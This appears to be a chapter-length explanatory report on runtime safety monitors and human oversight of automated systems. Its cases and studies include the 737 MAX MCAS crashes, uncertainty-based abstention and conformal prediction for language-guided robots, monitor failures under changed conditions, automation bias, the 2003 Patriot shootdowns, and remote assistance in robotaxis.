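### MCAS and the faulty sensor

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner shows how badly an automatic override can go wrong. Faulty sensor data caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

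Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). If the angle became too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The official investigations in Indonesia, Ethiopia and the United States revealed several differences from Auto GCAS:

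| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Navigation and terrain data, with checks that block a recovery after a relevant failure | One angle-of-attack sensor, with no comparison against the second |
| Authority | A 5 g pull-up that the pilot can interrupt | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, which pulling back on the control column did not stop |
| Repetition | Ends when the aircraft will clear the terrain | Could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it |
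| Crew knowledge | Training, a display and a notice of each recovery | No description in the pilots' manual |

Both crashes began with a wrong sensor reading. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that a miscalibrated replacement sensor on the Lion Air jet read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian jet, the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault and American investigators blamed a bird strike, but a simple comparison of the two sensors would have exposed the disagreement whatever its cause.

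Hobbs and colleagues note that bad data could also make Auto GCAS dangerous. Without safeguards, a failed navigation system could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the developers added hardware and software checks. When the data are good and only the timing is wrong, an unnecessary pull-up usually takes the aircraft away from the ground. An unnecessary MCAS activation, by contrast, pushed the nose down shortly after takeoff, when the aircraft had little height to spare.

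MCAS had more authority than it appeared to have because it could activate repeatedly. Pilots could stop a nose-down movement with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again while the sensor still read high. If the pilots reversed only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, five activations would leave the aircraft as far out of trim as one uncorrected activation. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept the aircraft under control with the trim switches for several minutes. After the first officer took over, the corrections became too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

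Two switches let pilots stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser by cutting the electrical power to its motor. A different crew had used them the evening before the Lion Air crash to get the same jet safely to Jakarta, but their maintenance entry did not mention this, and the next pilots had never heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS after the first crash and also used the switches. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

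Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the other alarms that a failed angle-of-attack sensor sets off. Real crews had to diagnose the problem while the control column shook to warn of a stall and their instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. In effect, Boeing relied on pilots as the backup for MCAS without testing them in the conditions they would face.

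The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. It compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. The redesign accepts losing MCAS when a sensor fails, and the developers of Auto GCAS made the same choice when they ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions.

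## Detecting uncertainty and abstaining

The redesigned MCAS stays off when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. This rule is easy to write because both sensors measure the same quantity. A driverless car that mistakes a child for a traffic cone has no second instrument to identify the child, so its designers need other signs that its perception may be wrong. When such a sign appears, the system can act more cautiously, gather more information, or abstain, which means withholding its decision and letting a backup controller or a person decide.

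### Noise and lack of knowledge

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from noise in the data. At dusk, a distant pedestrian and a post may appear as the same few dark pixels, and no amount of training would let a network distinguish them in that image. Other uncertainty, called epistemic, comes from lack of knowledge. A network that was never trained on images of overturned lorries may not recognise one even in perfect light, but more training data would fix this.

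The difference affects what the system should do. A car can often deal with noise by slowing down and taking more pictures as it gets closer. More pictures of the lorry may not help, so the car should treat its output as missing.

One way to separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge is to train several networks on the same data and compare their answers. Suppose two networks each estimate the probability that an object is a person. The uncertainty of one estimate p, in bits, is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The total uncertainty is H of the average estimate. The part due to noise is the average of the two H values, and the remainder is due to lack of knowledge.

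| Estimates | Total | Noise | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average estimate is 50% in both rows, so a monitor that used only the average could not distinguish them. The method can still miss errors when networks trained on the same data are confidently wrong in the same way, because their disagreement is then zero.

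In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. While the robot worked, their monitor measured how differently the two copies would generate the next movement and raised an alarm when the difference passed a threshold.

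They tested the monitor in simulation and on a real arm that stacked bowls and put a toy brick in a drawer, sometimes with unfamiliar objects such as a pan in the background. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it left alone, was 72%. The best alternative scored 64%, and random guessing would score 50%. In the real-robot tests, running a second network made each decision take about 1.5 times as long. Four copies raised the real-robot score from 73% to 78% but made each decision take 2.5 times as long.

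### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train and test a learned component. A detector for such inputs needs only a description of the training data, so it can run before the network does. But an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a mistake. In the robot tests, a pan in the background made the image unfamiliar without making the bowls harder to stack. Two detectors of unfamiliar images correctly raised no alarm in only 58% and 54% of successful runs, while the monitor that compared two copies of the network did so in 81%.

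The runway-detection experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows how much this matters. The network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Three monitors decided whether to reject each image, and these percentages follow from the published results:

| Monitor | What goes in | When it rejects an image | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
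|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Aircraft position and attitude | The aircraft is outside the planned approach cone | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | Brightness, saturation, edges and variety of pixel values | Any of these is extreme compared with the training images | 20% | 19% |
| Model error | Values inside the network | They fall outside the ranges recorded during correct detections | 20% | 8% |
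| All three | All of the above | Any monitor rejects it | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors, since rejecting a random 20% of images would also catch 20% of the errors. With all three monitors running, the system rejected 41% of the images, and the network was still wrong on about 18% of those it kept. However, the operating-domain monitor is mainly meant to enforce the design limits, even where the network works correctly outside them.

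The out-of-distribution monitor did much better when the researchers damaged the images. With mild random noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting nearly every image, including the 68% the network handled correctly. This is acceptable if such noise is rare. Medium "frosted" blur was harder to detect. The network failed on 39% of those images, and the out-of-distribution and model-error monitors together caught less than a third of the failures. Under the heaviest noise, the model-error monitor by itself caught only 6% of errors, perhaps because the noise also disturbed the internal values it reads.

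### Calibrated confidence and geometric checks

A network's confidence is calibrated if its outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Useful estimates also have to be sharp, meaning as narrow as the evidence allows. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway in an image and to give a standard deviation for each coordinate, typically about one pixel. The network was slightly overconfident, so a range that should contain the true position 95% of the time would contain it about 90% of the time. The researchers suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical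 use.

A network that is well calibrated on familiar images can still be confidently wrong on unfamiliar ones, so the software includes a check that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Using the runway's true dimensions, it finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners reported by the network. It then calculates where the corners should appear from there and measures the mismatch in units of the reported standard deviations.

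Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six, which leaves two for checking. If the reported standard deviations are right, the sum of the squared mismatches exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/2), so a threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm on 1% of good images.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position could make all four corners fit, so the check flagged the result. When the researchers introduced the same error into their other validation images, the check clearly separated the bad results from the good ones. The check fails when the errors are consistent with each other. For example, if somebody knocks the camera slightly out of line, all four corners shift together, and the software may find a wrong orientation that fits them perfectly.

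### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for turning confidence scores into a rule for when to abstain. It can guarantee an average error rate even if the scores are badly calibrated. The "split" version uses a set of calibration cases that the model did not see in training. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that receive instructions in everyday language. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. The method then works as follows:

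1. Collect N calibration cases and have a person mark the correct action in each.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence.
3. Choose a target error rate ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new case, keep every action for which 1 minus the confidence is at most q.

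With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

The new case's score is unknown because nobody has marked the correct action. But if the case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. In 90 of those places, the score is no larger than the threshold, so the correct action stays on the list. Ties can only raise the chance of keeping it. This reasoning holds however good or bad the model is.

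Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.82, so the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.18. A person tells it to put the bowl in the microwave. If the only bowl on the counter is plastic, the model might give picking it up a confidence of 0.93. Only that action remains, so the robot does it. If there is also a metal bowl, the confidences might be 0.52 for plastic and 0.40 for metal. Two actions remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person meant. It should also ask if no action remains.

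In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, which it knew only in part. The robot completed 74% of the trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help. However, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

With a weaker model, the robot asks more questions instead of making more errors. On a set of kitchen tasks with an 85% target, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases when it used the main model. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, it needed help in 86% of cases to choose the right plan as often. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and the robot's physical movements could still fail. With the main model, it had the right plan 87% of the time but finished the task 76% of the time.

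Long tasks need a different calibration. A robot with an independent 90% chance of being right at each of ten steps would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one calibration case and scored it by its worst step. For teams of robots, *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) has an uncertain robot get its teammates to choose their actions again in a different order before it asks a person. This may leave the robot with a single option.

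### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% target is an average over all cases, so the robot can meet it and still do badly in one group of cases. Suppose nine kitchens in ten are tidy, and the correct action stays on the list 95% of the time in those. The robot can then meet its target even if the correct action stays on the list only 45% of the time in cluttered kitchens. A designer who cares about cluttered kitchens should calibrate on them separately.

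The success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the threshold can work only 83% of the time if the sample is unlucky, or 95% if it is lucky. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold to be 99% sure that their particular calibration set met the target.

The method needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 10% error target, 99 for 1%, and almost a billion for the one-in-a-billion standard of commercial aviation. With fewer cases, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, but the remote agent in Austin did not.

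Above all, new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. This is the weakest assumption, because a robot's uncertainty monitor matters most when something has changed.

### Monitors under changed conditions

Engineers often use conformal prediction to set the threshold for a failure alarm. They record the highest uncertainty score in each of several successful runs and choose a threshold that few successful runs would cross. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. The number of runs also limits how low a false-alarm rate engineers can guarantee. Römer and colleagues used 10 successful runs for each real-world task, which is too few to guarantee a rate below 1 in 11.

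*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that the guarantee applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions. Ordinary use can take a robot outside those conditions, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior among the causes. A safeguard can also invalidate its own calibration. If a group of robots widens its safety margins, the robots move differently, and their prediction errors may no longer match the ones used to set the margins. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that tries to account for this shift when updating the margins.

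In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly a monitor can perform after conditions change. Their monitor was a small network that estimated the risk of failure at each moment from the internal values of a robot arm's control network. The researchers set its threshold in familiar conditions, then tested it with clutter, new objects, different lighting and different starting positions.

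On the real arm with one control network, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.41. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that the monitor catches. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, since about 58% of the test runs failed. The monitor's score is a very bad result, even though it is an average over nine threshold settings, some of them probably poor choices, and nobody would use a monitor that always predicts failure.

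The researchers then added runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects and reworded instructions, to the monitor's training and calibration data. This raised the score to 0.54, still below 0.73. With a second control network, the same additions raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 that always predicting failure would score. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes they did not include.

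Other recent results look better but are hard to compare. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor called Sentinel detected over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real tasks. Sentinel checks whether the robot's planned movements stay consistent over time and uses a vision-language model to track the robot's progress. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. When Römer and colleagues ran only the consistency check on their real robot, the check's balanced accuracy was at most 54%, close to guessing.

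*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) reached 79% accuracy on nine simulated tasks held out of training, using thresholds set from 20 runs per task. Its developers chose tasks on which the robot succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, so failures were common. Early warnings are less useful if they are often wrong. In tests in *ReAP* (2026), monitors that measured uncertainty about the robot's next action could warn early, but often with lower balanced accuracy than other monitors.

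Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that systems also monitor whether their assumptions still hold. For example, if engineers set a threshold to stop 10% of successful runs and it starts stopping 30%, the conditions have probably changed. This check would not detect a change that makes the robot wrong without making it less confident.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

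Failures were common in most of these robot tests. Serious hazards on a road or in the air are rare, and this greatly changes what an alarm means. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 inputs. A monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe inputs. In a million inputs, it produces:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 99 | 1 |
| No hazard | 9,999 | 989,901 |

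Of the 10,098 alarms, only 99 are real, or about 1 in 102. A vehicle that checks one input per second would have about 36 false alarms an hour. People would probably ignore such alarms, as F-16 pilots did with the early ground warnings, and they would nearly always be right to ignore any single one.

Detecting more of the hazards would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 100, only 1 alarm in 101 would be real. To make half of the alarms real, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 100, to 1 in 10,000.

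A second monitor can filter out most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it is as accurate as the first and checks only the inputs that triggered an alarm, it confirms about 98 of the 99 real hazards and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. If the two monitors share a camera, the second could help much less, because one bad image can mislead both.

Whether 1 real alarm in 102 is too few depends on how the vehicle responds. Suppose a collision does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, and stopping always prevents the collision. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1 in 1,000, so the vehicle should stop for every such alarm. If another car might hit it from behind, an unnecessary stop could do 50 times as much harm, and stopping would be worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard were above 1 in 20. The vehicle should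 then slow down or look again before stopping. Such thresholds are reliable only if the vehicle's probability estimates are well calibrated.

### Assurance monitors

*The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that makes these choices by repeatedly predicting the probability that a system will break a safety rule within a certain time. If the probability is low, the system continues. If the prediction is too uncertain, the monitor uses some power or computing time to get more data. When those resources have run out, it raises an alert, and the system changes course.

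One example is a simulated drone that has to stay out of no-fly zones. To save power, it normally estimates its position from motion sensors and by matching photographs to stored images, and turns on GPS only when necessary. Suppose its estimated position is 60 m from a zone, with a standard deviation of 40 m, which means there is a 7% chance that it is already inside. If the limit is 1%, the drone should turn on GPS. If the GPS reading also puts it 60 m away, but with a standard deviation of 5 m, the chance is negligible and the drone can carry on.

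More data helps when the uncertainty comes from imprecise measurements. But even a perfect GPS reading would not reveal a no-fly zone created after a drone took off.

The drone may also be unable to tell which of two distant places it is in, because photographs of cloud and open water look much alike. If there is a no-fly zone to the north of one place and another to the south of the other, turning away from one zone could take the drone into the other. The prototype assumes that the drone is in the most likely place, so it ignores the other possibility, which should make it cautious. Duracz and colleagues also warn that false alarms can make a stable system unstable, because each one triggers an unnecessary correction.

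### Synergistic Simplex

A second opinion is strongest when it comes from a component that works differently and that engineers can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned driving system with a simple obstacle detector based on laser measurements. Under stated conditions, the detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

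In an earlier design, Perception Simplex, the car braked to a stop whenever the detector found an important obstacle that the learned system had missed. This was safe but often unnecessary, because the detector had no lane information and could stop the car for an object in the next lane.

In Synergistic Simplex, the learned system and the safety layer exchange information. The learned system sends the lane positions to the safety layer, which brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those further away. The safety layer sends back any obstacles that the learned system missed, so that the learned system can plan a new route. The safety layer then checks the new plan and brakes if it is still unsafe.

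Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues prove that such reliance preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. That guarantee covers only failures of learned obstacle detection. The safety layer may not use any output that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then mislead both detectors.

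The exchange increases the risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault causes a dangerous action 20% of the time by itself, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. The paper's formulas then give a 92% chance of a dangerous action with no safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex.

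The researchers tested the lane information in a driving simulator, in clear daylight with no traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each of three systems drove ten times in each of two situations:

| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
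|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No system hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. When it was in the car's own lane, both safety systems stopped the car in time, but neither finished the route because each run ended when the car stopped. The learned system in these tests could not accept information about obstacles, so the researchers tested that link in a different simulator with a different planner, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links together.

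These are useful gains, but the conditions were easy. The guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away and that every sensor works, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Lane and obstacle detection also may not be independent, because the same learned system produced both from the same sensor data. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface could plausibly disrupt both at once. The tests also assumed correct lane detection. If the learned system wrongly placed a parked car in the next lane, the safety layer would release the throttle when it should brake.

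## People as the safeguard

Many of the monitors described so far end by handing the problem to a person. This helps only if the person has enough information to judge the situation, enough time to act and the authority to change what the machine does. People usually serve as a safeguard in one of three roles, which differ in what they demand:

| Role | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
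| Approving an action beforehand, such as a missile launch | Evidence about the target, not just the machine's conclusion | The machine waits for an answer | A refusal that the machine cannot bypass |
| Supervising with power to intervene, such as a safety driver in a test car | A continuous view of the surroundings and of what the machine intends to do | Enough to notice a problem, understand it and act before harm occurs | Controls that override the machine at once |
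| Answering a request for help, such as a question from a robotaxi | The scene, a clear question and what the machine will do with each answer | The vehicle can wait safely | The option to answer "I can't tell" and keep the vehicle where it is |

Supervision is probably the hardest of these jobs to do well. Neogi and colleagues point out that the Fitts report, a 1951 study of how to divide work between people and machines, calls humans poor *passive* monitors, though people often cite it as evidence that humans are bad at monitoring in general. A driver has to watch the road to steer, but someone supervising a car that has handled ten thousand junctions correctly has nothing to do at the next one that would keep their attention on the road.

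### When review lowers the error rate

It is natural to assume that an extra pair of eyes can only help, but reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a machine decides wrongly with probability p. A reviewer catches a share c of these errors, but also spoils a share e of the decisions that were right. The error rate after review is:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)e

This is lower than p only if pc is greater than (1 − p)e. Here are the results for a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and spoils 1% of correct decisions:

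| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 1.29% |
| 0.1% | 1.03% |

The reviewer greatly improves the worst machine's decisions but makes the best machine's ten times worse. When a machine errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changes more than about one in 141 of its correct decisions adds more errors than they remove. As machines improve, reviewers have to become more careful about changing correct decisions to avoid doing more harm than good.

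Review can still reduce harm in two situations. The first is when the machine refers only its hard cases, because p, the machine's error rate, is then higher among the cases the person sees. With p at 20%, the same reviewer cuts the error rate to 6.8%. The second is when a machine error does more damage than a spoiled decision. In the 1% example, review reduces total harm if a machine error does more than 1.4 times as much damage. This difference in severity is a good reason to require approval for a weapon release when the alternative is a missed shot, although in air defence a missed shot can also kill people.

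### Automation bias

The formula treats c and e as fixed, but both depend on how much the person trusts the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies. It leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag and to follow recommendations that contradict what they can see.

In a classic experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges to monitor. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations, even though the gauges showed the correct information.

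A more recent experiment with radiologists measured both sides of the review formula. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image, and the researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The last column below uses the results to calculate how often a machine would have to be wrong before these reviewers improved on it:

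| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Review helps if the machine errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 28% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group would have made most usable machines worse. This is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because choosing a neighbouring category counted as an error even though many such disagreements would not hurt a patient. Still, a designer who assumes an expert will catch 70% of a machine's errors needs evidence for that figure from the actual task.

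People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. Half received language model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received correct advice. All the doctors could consult other sources and were free to ignore the advice. Those given the flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

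These experiments took place in laboratories and clinics, and the size of the effect will differ in a cockpit or a remote assistance centre. But the effect is unlikely to reverse, because operators there also see a machine that is nearly always right and have less time to check it.

### Takeover time

A supervisor who notices a problem still needs time to take control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over a simulated car at about 70 mph, with no emergency and no deadline. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, during which the car would travel between 60 and 800 metres. A design that allows only the median time therefore gives half of all drivers too little time to take over.

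People can react faster under pressure, but they don't necessarily react well. In an earlier simulator study, *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner, but their decisions were generally worse. The shorter warning would have looked better if the study had measured only when drivers put their hands back on the wheel.

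In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, neither the machine nor its supervisor was ready. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* describes how a test car with a safety driver struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted their path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before impact.

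If the system had alerted the driver when it first detected the hazard, the driver would have had about as much time as the typical person in the 2017 simulator study needed. The NTSB blamed the driver's distraction, but it also criticised the developer, Uber, for failing to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

### One person and several vehicles

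Having one person supervise several vehicles saves staff, and it works up to a point. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did awareness of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

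That threshold gives a rough way to check a staffing plan. Suppose each question from a robotaxi takes an agent 20 seconds. An agent who is busy 70% of the time can answer 126 questions an hour. At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent, that allows about three questions per car per hour. This would be plenty on an ordinary day if questions are rare, so the ratio alone does not show that Waymo has too few agents.

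The calculation assumes that questions arrive independently, but they don't always. A blackout can trigger questions from many cars at once, as Stanford CIS describes. A supervisor who must watch for unannounced problems can handle far fewer than 43 vehicles, because watching takes time even when nothing happens.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air and missile defence system that classifies objects on its radar and can conduct much of an engagement automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

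The better-documented case involves a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and shot it down, killing both crew members.

The British inquiry traced the wrong label partly to the criteria in Patriot's software. These criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that one contributory factor was the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked the aircraft as friendly. FlightGlobal reports that nobody had detected the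 fault.

The battery's crew could have stopped the launch, but they were poorly placed to do so. Vital parts of their communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf, so the battery was working on its own. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry also found that the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

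The crew therefore had the authority to prevent the shootdown, but they lacked independent information, had very little time and had learned not to hesitate. They did more or less what the Army had taught them, though an investigator could call it automation bias. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on a related weakness. For 12 years, Patriot officers had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

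On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which then attacked the system's radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the rate of friendly shootdowns at 18% of engagements. This fits the other published figures, since Patriot apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, which would make two of its 11 shootdowns friendly.

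That percentage makes the classifier look much worse than it was. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, giving Patriot radars millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft outnumbered Iraqi missiles by thousands to one, so even a tiny error rate made a large share of the engagements wrong. Most alarms are false when hazards are rare for the same reason, but here false alarms led to missiles being fired at friendly aircraft.

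According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should play a greater part in choosing targets. The case for this is strong when most aircraft in the sky are friendly. It is weaker during a heavy missile attack, which the automatic mode was meant for, because a crew that deliberates over every track may let a missile through. More human control would also have achieved little in Kuwait if the people in control had seen only the same wrong label.

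Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled" that no one had robustly fixed a known weakness in identifying friendly aircraft.

### What companies disclose about remote staff

Patriot crews approve or stop an engagement. Most robotaxi companies use people in the gentler role of remote assistance. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about these staff. Five of the replies compare as follows:

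| Company | What remote staff can do | Location | One-way communication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve ones the car proposes | Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
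| Waymo | Give advice or, in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep forward | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Give guidance, such as a suggested path | US | 333 ms at worst |

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo told the senator that these numbers were trade secrets, and declined to describe any incidents in which remote advice had contributed to a crash or near miss. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate c or e, or tell whether the staff make the cars safer.

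In its report, Markey's office expresses considerable concern about communication delay and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters for Tesla, whose staff can sometimes drive the cars, although a car at 10 mph covers only 1.3 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters for a stopped car waiting for advice. Waymo says that the whole exchange takes seconds and that the car usually resolves its question before the agent answers.

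Working conditions may matter more. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their desks. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and measures them on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could encourage agents to answer quickly when a longer look would be safer, especially since each question takes only seconds and most are presumably trivial.

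### The Austin school bus

On January 12, 2026, a remote agent's wrong answer sent a stopped Waymo car past a school bus that was loading children in Austin. According to the NTSB, the bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, in clear daylight. The Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus on its side of the road.

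While the Waymo car waited for an agent in Novi, Michigan, to answer the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", another car passed the bus in the lane to its right. The agent then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it did the same.

In terms of the review formula, the agent in Austin turned a correct decision into a wrong one, whereas in Kuwait the machine was wrong and the people failed to correct it. A company that measures only how often its staff resolve situations a car can't handle would miss errors like the one in Austin.

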